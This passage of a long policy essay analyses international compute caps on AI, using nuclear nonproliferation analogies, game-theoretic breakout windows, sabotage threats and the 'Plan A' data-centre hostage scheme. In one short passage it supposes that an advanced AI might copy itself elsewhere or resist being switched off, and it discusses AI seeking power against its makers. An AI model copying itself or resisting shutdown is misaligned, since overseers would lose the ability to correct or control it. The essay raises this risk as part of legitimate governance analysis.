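| 18 months | 6.5 months | 22.8 |

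An agreement between equals can start only if the decisive lead is at least 6.89 months. The size of that lead depends on what a country could do with slightly better AI. If a few months' lead were enough to disable a rival's data centres or weapons, the agreement would fail from the start. If the cheating country had to build new weapons or factories first, the other country would have longer to respond. Nobody has good evidence on how large the decisive lead is, and the table shows that it matters more than almost anything else in the model.

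Equality can also help, because an agreement between two countries with equal windows lasts longest when their prospects in an open race are equal too. Gan varies how much control each country could expect to win in such a race. If the leader could expect 60 percent of the control, the follower would have less to gain from cooperating and more reason to cheat, and the agreement would stop working in month 2.9 instead of month 18.9.

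### A ceiling that lets the follower rise

Gan models a pause that freezes both countries where they are. Under a compute cap that lets late entrants catch up, a follower that started six months behind could legally draw level, which would move the two countries from Gan's main example towards the case where they are equal. Applying Gan's results to such a cap is therefore an inference.

The loss of warning time for the leader would then depend on how many chips the late entrant has. If a country with the leader's compute takes 12 months to gain a decisive lead, a country at the same level with a seventh of the compute would take about 22 months, and one with a hundredth about three and a half years. These figures come from extending Gan's formula to countries with unequal compute at the start of a pause. They suggest that letting a country with few chips reach the cap would reduce warning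 time only a little at first, while a country with about as many chips as the leader could be dangerous within a year.

The extension doesn't account for the chips that late entrants would probably buy as they advanced. It also leaves out better methods, which would keep moving both countries closer to a dangerous system under a fixed cap, while in Gan's pause neither country gets closer.

### What the dates depend on

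Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and they rest on some debatable choices, such as what counts as a successful breakout. In the main example, the follower succeeds by overtaking the paused leader. A follower that cheated from the first day, while the leader waited out a full 36-month pause, would still not finish the takeoff first. The leader would restart on schedule and finish in month 39.6, because its research is so much faster. The 18.9-month limit therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

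Gan also assumes that the leader's window stays fixed at 12 months. If the leader could also cheat, its growing stock of chips would shorten the time the follower has to respond. With a decisive lead of 12 months, the agreement would then stop working in month 12.4, as it does between equals.

The scores are also based on milder dangers than the rest of the model. In the full scenario, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. A leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join such a race, so its threat to restart would not be credible and monitoring would not deter cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly. The agreement works only from month 6.1, when the threat becomes credible, to month 10.4.

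The agreement would still fail if the estimated danger were lower. If full-speed development carried a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the threat to restart would be believable from the first day, but avoiding a race would be worth less to both countries, and they would almost immediately stop paying for enough monitoring. Such an agreement works only if governments fear a race enough to pay for inspections, but not so much that they would let a cheater win rather than restart development.

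Even when the agreement can work, mutual racing is still possible, as it was for some values in the rearmament game. The model shows when cooperation is possible but does not predict whether governments would achieve it.

### Ten parties instead of two

Extending Gan's two-country model to ten countries is an inference, but the scores in the example suggest that a larger group would find it harder to respond to a breakout. With those scores, a country restarts after a breakout only if it expects to win more than a third of the control at stake. Two equal countries can each expect half, but if ten equal countries all restarted, each could expect only a tenth, and each would prefer to leave the dangerous work of responding to another country. A government planning a breakout might count on that reluctance.

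Smaller shares would also make cheating more tempting. If a successful breakout still won full control and the risk of catastrophe in a race stayed at 40 percent, the shortest workable window would rise from 6.89 months with two equal countries to about 14 months with three and 30 with ten. This assumes that the other countries would restart if they caught the cheater, and that countries shared the cost of monitoring so that none paid a higher rate.

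The real figures may well be lower. A country that broke out would have to stay ahead of nine rivals instead of one, which would make it less likely to win everything. Nine governments also have more spies and satellites than one, and any of them could raise the alarm. Two or three of the strongest might respond on behalf of the rest.

But a few strong countries can respond together only if they trust each other. Forethought considers a case in which Europe has caught up with the United States and China, and China can reach some European data centres that the United States cannot. If Europe broke the agreement, the United States would have to rely on China to help stop it. China and Europe could also break out together, and the United States might be unable to stop them.

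## Testing the analogy premise by premise

The case against letting late entrants rise to a compute cap rests on four premises: that developers at the cap could exceed it quickly, that having more of them makes the cap more likely to collapse, that having more of them also makes a collapse worse, and that nuclear threshold states are a fair guide to how such developers would behave. The fourth premise is the weakest, because several of the reasons threshold states have held back from building weapons for decades would not apply to AI developers in the same way.

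### How far past the cap the danger lies

The physics of a chain reaction determines how much enriched uranium a bomb needs, whereas negotiators would choose the number in a compute cap, and nothing special happens when a training run passes it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reports a correlation of more than 95 percent between a model's training compute and its performance on standard tests, with steady improvement across 15 orders of magnitude. On that evidence, a model trained with slightly more compute than the cap allows would perform slightly better than one trained at the cap.

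Even a developer that far exceeded the cap might gain little. Grok 4 used about 500 times as much compute as MIRI's draft would allow, and it caused no catastrophe. With better training methods, the same amount of compute would produce a stronger model, but nobody knows whether that model would be dangerous.

Defenders of the premise can answer that the scale may have a step somewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues call fully automated AI research an "intelligence recursion", because each generation of AI would design the next. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does research at 100 times human speed. Together the copies would supply the raw labour of a million researchers, but even if they made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that most projections put the time from recursion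 to superintelligence at months to years. The step could lie just above the cap or at thousands of times as much compute.

Other governments might not notice when a rival reached superintelligence, because the first superintelligent AI would probably leave no trace like the radioactive particles from a nuclear test. According to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, American and British weather aircraft detected the first Soviet test by collecting such particles on paper filters. Some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe that the test had happened.

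A developer at the cap with enough chips could pass it quickly, but that doesn't show it could quickly build a dangerous system. Other governments would still have to take a large breach seriously, because they couldn't tell in time whether it was dangerous.

### How the risk grows with the number of parties

If each party has an independent 2 percent chance of breaking out in any given year, the chance that at least one does is about 6 percent with three parties and 33 percent with twenty. The last column below uses half a percent a year, roughly the rate at which latent states have built nuclear weapons.

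| Parties | One year, at 2 percent each | Ten years, at 2 percent each | Ten years, at 0.5 percent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 45% | 14% |
| 10 | 18% | 87% | 39% |
| 20 | 33% | 98% | 63% |

Twenty parties would be as safe as three only if each party's risk fell from 2 percent to about 0.3 percent a year. In general, the risk per party has to fall about as fast as the number of parties rises.

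In practice, many developers would react to the same events, such as a war or a leaked training method, so their decisions would be linked. In the extreme case, all twenty would break out together or not at all. The yearly chance of a collapse would then be 2 percent instead of 33 percent, but all twenty would start racing at once.

One breakout could also lead to others. If each remaining party had an even chance of following the first one out, a group of three would have one follower on average, and a group of twenty would have nine or ten. Some parties might break out just because they expected others to, as in the rearmament game, so the risk per party could grow with the size of the group. If that yearly risk rose by a tenth of a percentage point for every party beyond the third, it would be 3.7 percent for each of twenty parties, and the yearly chance of at least one breakout would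 be 53 percent.

Deterrence, by contrast, strengthens as the group grows, because more governments might respond to a breach. Every party also has a stake in preventing an AI that nobody can control. A Lowy Institute commentary questions whether this shared stake would restrain anyone. Its argument is that the winner of a race would keep the whole prize while everyone shared the risk of ruin, so each power would accept the risk. That argument assumes the danger is fixed, but in Gan's example it doubles when a second country joins the race. A government that believed its entry would increase the danger would have a selfish reason to stay out, though in Gan's scoring it would still do slightly better by racing than by letting its rival win.

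The calculation also assumes that the extra seventeen parties would pose no risk outside the agreement. That is doubtful for a state with many chips, which could refuse to join and build what it liked. A party that only rents its chips adds almost nothing to the risk of a successful breakout. But more parties with large clusters probably make an agreement more fragile, since the nuclear record gives no evidence that the risk per party falls as the number of parties grows.

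### Whether a lead in AI would be decisive

The damage from a collapse depends partly on what the winner of the resulting race could do to the others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to get one's way through every form of power and to keep that position indefinitely. It describes whether such an advantage is technically possible as deeply uncertain.

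Hendrycks and colleagues think that sole possession of superintelligence could give a state this kind of dominance. AI might reveal the positions of a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or improve missile defence enough to stop retaliation. A short lead could be enough if research sped up. At ten times today's pace, a three-month lead would be worth 30 months of research at today's pace. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, are less sure that a large gap would open. They point out that AI advanced gradually from 2022 to 2025, with China about six months behind, and that a follower could steal the leader's weights.

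The political scientist James Fearon argues that even a large gap would not be decisive against a nuclear power. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) starts from the point that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet it is quite secure against invasion. To undo that security, AI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroyed all of a country's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

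Fearon considers both unlikely. A disarming strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right at the first attempt, without a realistic test beforehand. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and choose some of its moves at random. It could also keep missile submarines in a large lake, out of reach of the forces that hunt them at sea. If missile defence became perfect, it could smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities in advance. Fearon concedes that an AI capable of controlling people's minds would defeat all these measures, but thinks policy can't be based on an AI that can do anything the laws of physics allow.

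Countermeasures take time, and the defender might not have enough. Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike* that an attacker with an AI lead could improve its methods faster than the defender could adapt, and estimates that a usable first strike would take two to five years after the lead became large enough. OpenAI warns that armed forces are unprepared for a century of progress in military science every decade. At that rate, America's new Columbia-class submarines would be outdated before the last of the twelve made its first deployment.

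The Modern War Institute expects AI to help both those who hide weapons and those who look for them, so any decisive lead may be brief and hard to measure. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, interviewed by Rodriguez (2026), also think deterrence will probably survive.

A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to show how much depends on this dispute. Suppose a nuclear first strike wins a prize worth *V* with probability *π*, and otherwise brings retaliation that costs *D*. The attack itself costs *I*. Striking first pays only if:

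*V > [I + (1 − π)D] ÷ π*

If *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, a strike with a 90 percent chance of disarming the enemy is worthwhile if the prize is worth more than about 12. If the chance is only 10 percent, the prize must be worth more than 910. The paper assumes that an AI leader would face no retaliation, because the loser would be powerless, and concludes that deterrence fails. If Fearon is right, the loser would still have nuclear missiles that the leader would have to fear.

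Fearon has the better argument about the United States and China. The leading country would have to stay ahead for years and then risk its own cities on an untested attack. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so many late entrants would have to rely on an ally's weapons or go without nuclear protection.

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, points out that a state might also attack because it believes a rival is close to being able to launch a disarming strike, even if such a strike is impossible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that such fears could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

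### The risk of an accident by any party

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that loses control of an AI in a hurried race endangers all the others. This would be as true of the tenth-placed racer as of the leader if both had built something powerful enough. Nuclear weapons are a poor guide to this risk because a bomb stays where its owner leaves it, while an advanced AI might copy itself elsewhere or resist attempts to switch it off. Fearon says he has no considered view on this problem, so his argument is no reason to worry less about it.

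If each racer had an independent 10 percent chance of such an accident, the chance of at least one would be 19 percent with two racers and 65 percent with ten. Independence is doubtful here too. If all ten used the same flawed safety method, they would tend to succeed or fail together, and ten might be little more dangerous than one. The first to finish might also stop the others. But ten close rivals would have less time to be careful than two, which could raise each one's chance of an accident.

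Experts disagree about how likely an accident is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that AI seeking power against its makers' wishes poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials in an AI race might tolerate a risk of 10 percent or more if the alternative was falling behind. By comparison, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

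The premise that more racers make a collapse worse therefore rests more firmly on the risk of accidents than on fears of conquest. Fearon's main worry also supports this premise. He expects advanced AI to help individuals and small groups make biological and chemical weapons, and each developer above the cap would be one more place from which a dangerous model could leak.

### Where compute differs from uranium

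*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares compute with uranium in an appendix. Factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train models, much as mines supply the ore that enrichment plants turn into fuel or bomb material. Both processes are long, expensive and potentially open to monitoring.

Chips may be easier to control in one way, because some steps in making them depend on a single company, while each dual-use product on the main nuclear export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But chips aren't radioactive, so they're harder to detect at a border than nuclear material.

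Sastry and colleagues note that the analogy is inexact. A chip does the processing, so it corresponds to a centrifuge, and a data centre corresponds to an enrichment plant. If so, the closest equivalent of a stockpile of enriched uranium is a collection of trained models, which behaves very differently.

Anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them, and running a model takes far less compute than training it. Published information about bomb design has done limited damage because readers still need fissile material, but published weights let people skip the training. Sastry and colleagues find no obvious nuclear parallel to this. Copying could make a breakout less rewarding, since rivals might steal the model, but it also lets a new party start from someone else's model.

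AI models also help to build their successors. Permitted models could do much of the engineering for a team that plans to exceed the cap, whereas the plutonium Japan has stored for decades doesn't help anyone design a warhead. Most latent states held reserves that changed slowly, so their long restraint is weak evidence about how AI developers will behave when their existing models can help them build more capable ones.

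Only governments have decided to build nuclear weapons, usually for security or prestige, but private companies own many of the largest AI clusters, and a company might exceed a compute cap to win customers. Narang explains nuclear hedging in terms of threats, protectors and domestic politics, which explain little about such a company's behavior. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage describes AI companies that already cut corners on safety because of competition. However, a company's government can cut off its electricity or seize its chips. If that government wants to keep the agreement, it can stop a breakout more easily than outsiders could stop Iran.

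The permitted systems would be in daily use throughout the economy, so a party would have a good excuse for owning many chips. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which American officials see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military AI are often the same thing. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to examine a country's military and commercial secrets. A nuclear plant serves a narrower purpose, so inspectors can learn a good deal while seeing less.

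Finally, no alliance yet offers an AI counterpart of the nuclear umbrella that protects Japan and other American allies. Such a guarantee might promise to defend an ally against a rival's superior AI, but under a compute cap no party could lawfully keep a superior system. Existing alliances would provide some of this protection if Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still deter a country that leads in AI. If he is wrong, a country without advanced AI could not rely on the kind of protection that has kept Japan from building nuclear weapons.

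Some of the warnings in the nuclear record apply to AI better than its reassurance does. North Korea and Iran both kept hardware that let them move quickly once a deal failed, and other governments responded slowly. An AI agreement could easily have both problems.

### Sabotage as the counterpart of air strikes

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, as some have sabotaged nuclear plants. Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, any state that sought a monopoly on superintelligence would expect this response. Rivals could begin with spying and covert tampering, such as corrupting a training run, then move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already exists and could keep the great powers from racing. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that it relies on preemption rather than retaliation,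 and compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

Israel and the United States have bombed nuclear plants in Iraq, Syria and Iran, none of which had nuclear weapons. China and the United States both have them, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something ostensibly harmless. They think either might still risk nuclear war to avoid a decisive disadvantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. Late entrants without nuclear weapons would be easier targets, so the parties to an agreement would face unequal threats of sabotage.

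Strikes on data centres might also cause a shorter delay than the destruction suggests. Suppose a country's stock of chips grows 2.6-fold a year and an attack destroys 90 percent of it. If new chips kept arriving as planned, the country would regain its old total in about eight months. If the attack also cut the supply of new chips by 90 percent, recovery would take about 2.4 years. The government could shorten the delay by giving all surviving chips to its leading project.

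Under a low cap, the chips that survive an attack could still be enough for a large breach. If China has 4 million H100-equivalents, losing 90 percent would leave 400,000, which together could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a week. This rough estimate ignores damage to power supplies and the difficulty of connecting scattered chips, both of which would lengthen the delay. It suggests that an attacker would have to keep striking, or also destroy the chip factories, to delay a determined country for years.

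Critics doubt that the threat of attack would deter anyone. Wildeford and Delaney argue that a state could advance in steps, each too small to justify an attack, and that attackers would have to fear escalation. In 2018, American policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. AI Frontiers adds that a state that fears missing a rival's breakthrough may attack on poor evidence, and that its rival, knowing this, may attack sooner. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became well protected against sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

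Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague threat can still work. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has used a cyberattack to shut down the US power grid. They also propose automated AI research as a line that states should not cross, and argue that most of the dangers critics describe come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. These are fair arguments for discussing the threats openly, but they do not make a mistaken attack less likely.

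An agreement would remove some of the vagueness. Brundage distinguishes a preemptive strike from a threat of force against a party that has broken well-defined standards, and a compute cap would supply such a standard. The standard would be imperfect, since a party could exceed the cap harmlessly or become dangerous while obeying it. More parties would also mean more governments that might misread a new data centre and attack it.

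Researchers at RAND have looked for ways to achieve stability without such threats. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons. If these measures worked, they would reduce the value of being first, which was the strongest influence on whether states raced in the rearmament game.

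## Letting states catch up without a short breakout time

Governments have tried to slow the spread of nuclear latency by supplying fuel to states that might otherwise build enrichment plants, limiting the plants that exist, and attaching conditions to leaving a treaty. Each approach has a possible AI counterpart, though some of the pairings below are inferences. With any of these counterparts, a late entrant could use AI at the compute cap without holding the hardware to break out quickly, but it would give up some independence.

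### Fuel without enrichment plants

About 30 countries run nuclear power reactors, and well over half of them buy all their enrichment abroad. An enrichment plant would cost a country with a few reactors far more than it would save.

Cost also explains much of the restraint in reprocessing. *Time for Nuclear Recycling?* (Pochon 2026) gives economics as the main reason only France reprocesses its spent fuel on a large scale. France and Britain also reprocessed other countries' fuel, on condition that the owners eventually took back everything, including the waste. The two countries preferred to return plutonium as finished reactor fuel, which is harder to turn into a bomb than separated plutonium. Germany used this service after dropping plans for its own plant, but Japan used it while building its own plant at Rokkasho, so a foreign supplier does not always replace a national plant.

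A customer also has to trust its supplier. In the 1970s Iran bought a stake in Eurodif, an enrichment plant in France, and lent the project a billion dollars. After the 1979 revolution France refused to deliver the uranium, and Iranian officials have cited this ever since as a reason to enrich at home.

Fuel banks are meant to ease states' fear of losing access to reactor fuel. The IAEA keeps up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, about enough to load one large reactor, for members that cannot buy fuel on the market. Russia keeps its own reserve at Angarsk in Siberia. No country is known to have drawn on either. A state can use the IAEA's bank without renouncing enrichment, so the bank reduces the need for a national enrichment plant but does not prevent a state from building one.

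Joint ownership gives customers a firmer claim. Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Armenia each bought a share in a Russian enrichment centre at Angarsk, which entitled them to its services but not its technology. Urenco's history shows why Russia kept the technology to itself. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, took Urenco's centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them to make bomb material.

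The United States has asked some partners for a legally binding promise not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. It has about two dozen nuclear cooperation agreements, and only those with the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan contain one. The Emirati agreement lets the UAE ask for new terms if the United States gives another country in the region a better deal. Jordan and Saudi Arabia resisted making the same promise for years.

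Many states refuse because they think such offers discriminate. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers deny enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any state that did not already have a full-scale working plant. Even allies such as Canada objected to permanently separating states with plants from those without, and in 2011 the suppliers adopted a list of criteria instead of a ban. In the meantime, Argentina, Australia and South Africa had shown new interest in enrichment. Some analysts thought they wanted to have plants before any ban took effect.

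An AI agreement that froze latecomers below the leaders could set off a similar rush to buy chips before it took effect. This is a reason to let latecomers rise to the cap, provided they can use chips they do not control.

### Supervised compute

A supervised cluster would be the closest AI counterpart to bought fuel. MIRI proposes giving members of its agreement access to the coalition's clusters for socially beneficial uses, with richer members bearing more of the cost. States that stayed out would get no chips, and members could ban imports of their AI services. Under the draft treaty, owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into larger monitored data centres and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not think this would be too onerous, since cloud customers already use chips remotely.

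As with rented chips, a late entrant that trained at the cap on such a cluster would gain no hardware for a breakout. It would also have to send sensitive data to a foreign site and accept that somebody else could cut off its access. The United States moved to cut off Chinese companies' access in November 2026.

Few countries would lose much independence this way, because few have much now. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were on American soil in May 2025. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think-tank, points out that a national data centre usually replaces dependence on American cloud companies with dependence on other American technology, and that it is hard to envision any national project outside China becoming wholly independent in the near term. Still, unlike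 a government that rents computing power, one that already has its chips can keep using them for some years after a supplier turns hostile.

The comparison with nuclear fuel is weakest when supply is cut off. A reactor runs for a year or more on one load of fuel, and its operator can store several years' supply. Nobody can store computing, so a cut-off takes effect the same day. A fuel bank can take months to respond, but a compute bank would need spare chips already running in a neutral country, under a body that no single supplier controlled. A member could reduce the harm from a cut-off by keeping copies of permitted models at home, with enough chips to run the most important services.

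Europe already has something like Urenco for computing. Through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the EU and more than 30 countries share the cost and use of several supercomputers. The largest, JUPITER, is in Germany and has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. At 40 percent utilisation, it would perform 10^26 FLOP in about four months. Germany is the only member that could physically seize JUPITER, though the others can use it.

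Shared clusters therefore concentrate breakout capacity in the host country. If ten states each had 20,000 H100s at home, each would need nearly five months to reach 10^26 FLOP. If they moved all the chips to one of the ten, the other nine would have almost no breakout capacity, but the host could reach 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks.

An AI agreement could divide shared clusters among several hosts, as planners proposed for nuclear plants in 1946, or choose hosts with few experienced developers. The second option would work only as long as the host could not hire experienced developers or replace them with AI.

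### Limits on the chips a state holds

The Iran deal left centrifuges in the country but limited their number, and an AI agreement could do the same with chips. The MIRI draft would mainly control where chips are and how they are used. Within 120 days, each party would have to move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites, then update its register at least every 90 days. It would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and could not spread them over more sites than inspectors could monitor.

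The draft lets the United States and China jointly limit how many AI chips the world produces each year, though it doesn't set a national quota. Production would cover replacements and modest growth, so that no party could build up a large stock and then leave. Scher and colleagues are stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips. Sales of equipment would need American and Chinese consent even between members, because chips are useful for only a few years, while a party that built its own factories before leaving could keep making them.

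A quota strict enough to guarantee a year's warning would leave most countries short of chips. As calculated earlier, about 8,000 H100s can reach 10^26 FLOP in a year. The world has roughly 44 million H100-equivalents, or one for every 190 people, so 8,000 is the share, by population, of a country of 1.5 million. Poland's share would be about 200,000, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in two weeks. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, the quota would have to fall to about 300 chips after three years to keep the same warning time.

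The United States briefly adopted national chip quotas to protect its lead in AI rather than to support an agreement. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited most countries to about 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027 unless they got special permission. The rule exempted 18 allies, and Poland, a member of both NATO and the EU, complained that it was not among them. The rule drew the charge of discrimination even though a country with 50,000 chips could have reached 10^26 FLOP in about two months. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

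A late entrant could have more chips at home if those chips could run models but not train them. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. The MIRI draft would let inspectors restrict those connections, and they would keep switched off any chips whose activity they could not verify. Like the Iran deal's enrichment ceiling, this would permit civilian use while adding to the work needed for a breakout.

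The extra work might not take long. A government that expelled the inspectors could install faster cables, especially if it had bought them in advance. Researchers are also looking for ways to train over slow connections, which is one reason the draft restricts that research. Chips limited to running models would still give a late entrant more of what it wants than a quota of 8,000, and they could make up most of its stock if it trained its models on shared clusters abroad.

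### Data centres as hostages in Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A* (July 2026) is the most detailed proposal that lets others catch up. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to prevent runaway AI self-improvement and delay superintelligence until about 2040. They raise the permitted level of AI together and publish their research, so other companies and countries also reach the frontier.

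Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the scenario's text, explains how the two countries would monitor chips. They would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate existing ones through power use and sales records, and move them to sites both countries could audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that the countries could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. The monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare.

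A cheater could use only the remaining 1.5 percent. In one version of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses half of them for AI research. The open projects would therefore have about 200 times as much research compute. Plan A also holds back improvements in training methods, which a covert project could copy, and relies more on adding chips, which can't be copied. On these assumptions, a covert project would need more than a decade to reach a runaway period of its own.

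That estimate is for a long research programme, and a single large training run would take far less time. At 40 percent utilisation, 500,000 H100s could reach 10^26 FLOP in six days and 10^28 in about 19 months. The hidden stock could also be larger. The AI Futures Project's 80 percent range for what China could divert without leaving clear evidence is 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute. If the world had 200 million H100-equivalents, that would be between 200,000 and 2.8 million.

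The covert project is assumed to have the equivalent of 500,000 H100s, which is not an enormous number to lose track of by current standards. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, so the project's chips amount to about three weeks of those shipments.

For open breaches, Plan A relies on what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. Each country would put its new data centres where the other could disable them, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, or fit them with switches that let the other shut them down. If the deal failed, each side could destroy what the other had built since signing. A country that broke out would then have roughly the computing power it had at the start.

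This is the project's answer to the charge that a pause would make a later race faster, according to Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Forethought, which made that criticism, expects compute to grow about 100-fold by 2033 and 100-fold again by 2040. At the speed-up it assumes, the destruction would have to be almost complete:

| State of the deal when it fails | Compute left, relative to the start | Length of a runaway period that would have taken a year |
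|---|---|---|
| 2033, nothing destroyed | 100 times | About 2 weeks |
| 2033, 90 percent destroyed | 10 times | About 10 weeks |
| 2033, 99 percent destroyed | The same | About a year |
| 2040, 99 percent destroyed | 100 times | About 2 weeks |

By 2040, the two sides would have to destroy 99.99 percent of all compute to get back to where they started. Forethought adds that unused software improvements would also build up, and destroying chips would not remove them.

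The late entrants would get data centres on their territory, access to the permitted models and a share of the wealth from AI. In return, they would follow the rules with little or no say over them. Astral Codex Ten treats their membership as a nice gesture that the plan does not strictly need, because no other country could do much with AI if it acted alone. That may be true at first, but less so as the late entrants catch up.

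In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient places rather than as governments with their own interests. Hosts, chipmaking countries and cloud companies would bargain over access, exemptions and security guarantees. Friedman also doubts that making data centres vulnerable would make the agreement stable.

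A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, explains why it might not. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, but there is no equally clear sign that a rival is about to build a dangerous AI. Experts would disagree about the evidence, and leaders would have to decide whether to wreck both economies. A country that depended less on AI than its rival might even gain by destroying everyone's chips. The plan also has no agreed procedure for settling disputes before that point, and in the scenario the two presidents threaten and yell at each other until they compromise.

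Replying to the essay, one of the plan's authors said the team had debated how much structure to include, and argued that research transparency and mutual vulnerability would still be better than the present situation. That is a reasonable defence of a sketch, but governments would hardly let a rival hold power over their economies without knowing the rules for using it.

The hostage arrangement also becomes harder to manage with more parties. Suppose each rival with a shutdown switch has a 1 percent chance a year of using it by mistake or over an unrelated quarrel. If nine rivals each hold a switch and decide independently, the chance that at least one misuses it in a given year is almost 9 percent. Requiring several of them to agree would reduce that risk but slow the response to a real breakout.

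Plan A*, a variant raised in online discussion of the scenario, avoids part of the problem. It would heavily restrict the supply of chips instead of allowing a huge build-up, and accept that training methods would keep improving. Its supporter thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. There would be fewer chips to destroy if the agreement failed, but late entrants would also get fewer of the data centres that Plan A offers them.

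### Notice periods and the terms of exit

Iran's reactions to the Eurodif dispute and to the American withdrawal in 2018 suggest that states value being able to leave an arrangement that no longer benefits them. Finke makes the same point about AI, arguing that governments' views of the technology will change quickly and that a government that cannot leave lawfully may break the rules. An exit clause therefore makes it easier for a late entrant to join, but it can let the entrant leave with whatever it has acquired.

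Finke surveyed the exit terms of arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that laid down when the job would be done and the treaty could end. Most of them deal with a single party that wants to leave:

| Agreement | Notice | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | The party must explain what extraordinary events justify leaving |
| New START, on US and Russian nuclear arms (2010) | 3 months | Extraordinary events |
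| START, its predecessor (1991) | 6 months | Extraordinary events |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 12 months | A party at war stays bound until the conflict ends |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | 12 months | No notice in the first three years |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years | One party's notice ends the treaty for all |
| Finke's proposal for AI | 4 months | Extraordinary events |
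| MIRI draft | 12 months | The party must give up or disable its clusters |

(Finke's appendix gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty's notice as six months, but Article X says three.)

Finke chose a four-month notice period for withdrawal so that members could stay ahead of an outsider building a data centre. Without such an outsider, Finke would not recommend a withdrawal clause at all. Bringing in every state with enough chips would therefore remove the main reason for a short notice period.

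Finke would also have the whole agreement expire after five years unless the parties had agreed on conditions for relaxing it or voted for a two-year extension. But developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend its last months preparing for larger training runs, so every party might be ready to race when it expired.

Under the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues, a state would lose much more by leaving. During the 12 months' notice, it would have to remove its large clusters and chipmaking equipment from its territory, or permanently disable them, while the other parties watched. If it later worked towards superintelligence, the other parties could still sabotage or attack the project. American nuclear cooperation agreements contain a milder provision, which lets the United States demand its material and equipment back if the partner tests a nuclear device or ends its IAEA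 safeguards.

A state planning a breakout would probably refuse to hand anything over, much as North Korea kept its plutonium when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues mention chips that stop working unless several parties keep renewing their licences. The other parties could then disable a departing state's clusters by letting the licences lapse, without sending in soldiers or inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip security that could resist a capable government. Late entrants might also fear that a rival would withhold a licence over an unrelated dispute.

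Until such chips exist, the value of a notice period depends on how many chips the departing state holds. A state with 100,000 H100s that expelled the inspectors on the day it gave notice could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run long before a notice period of three or four months ended. The run would take the full four months only if the state had no more than about 24,000 H100s, roughly as many as JUPITER has.
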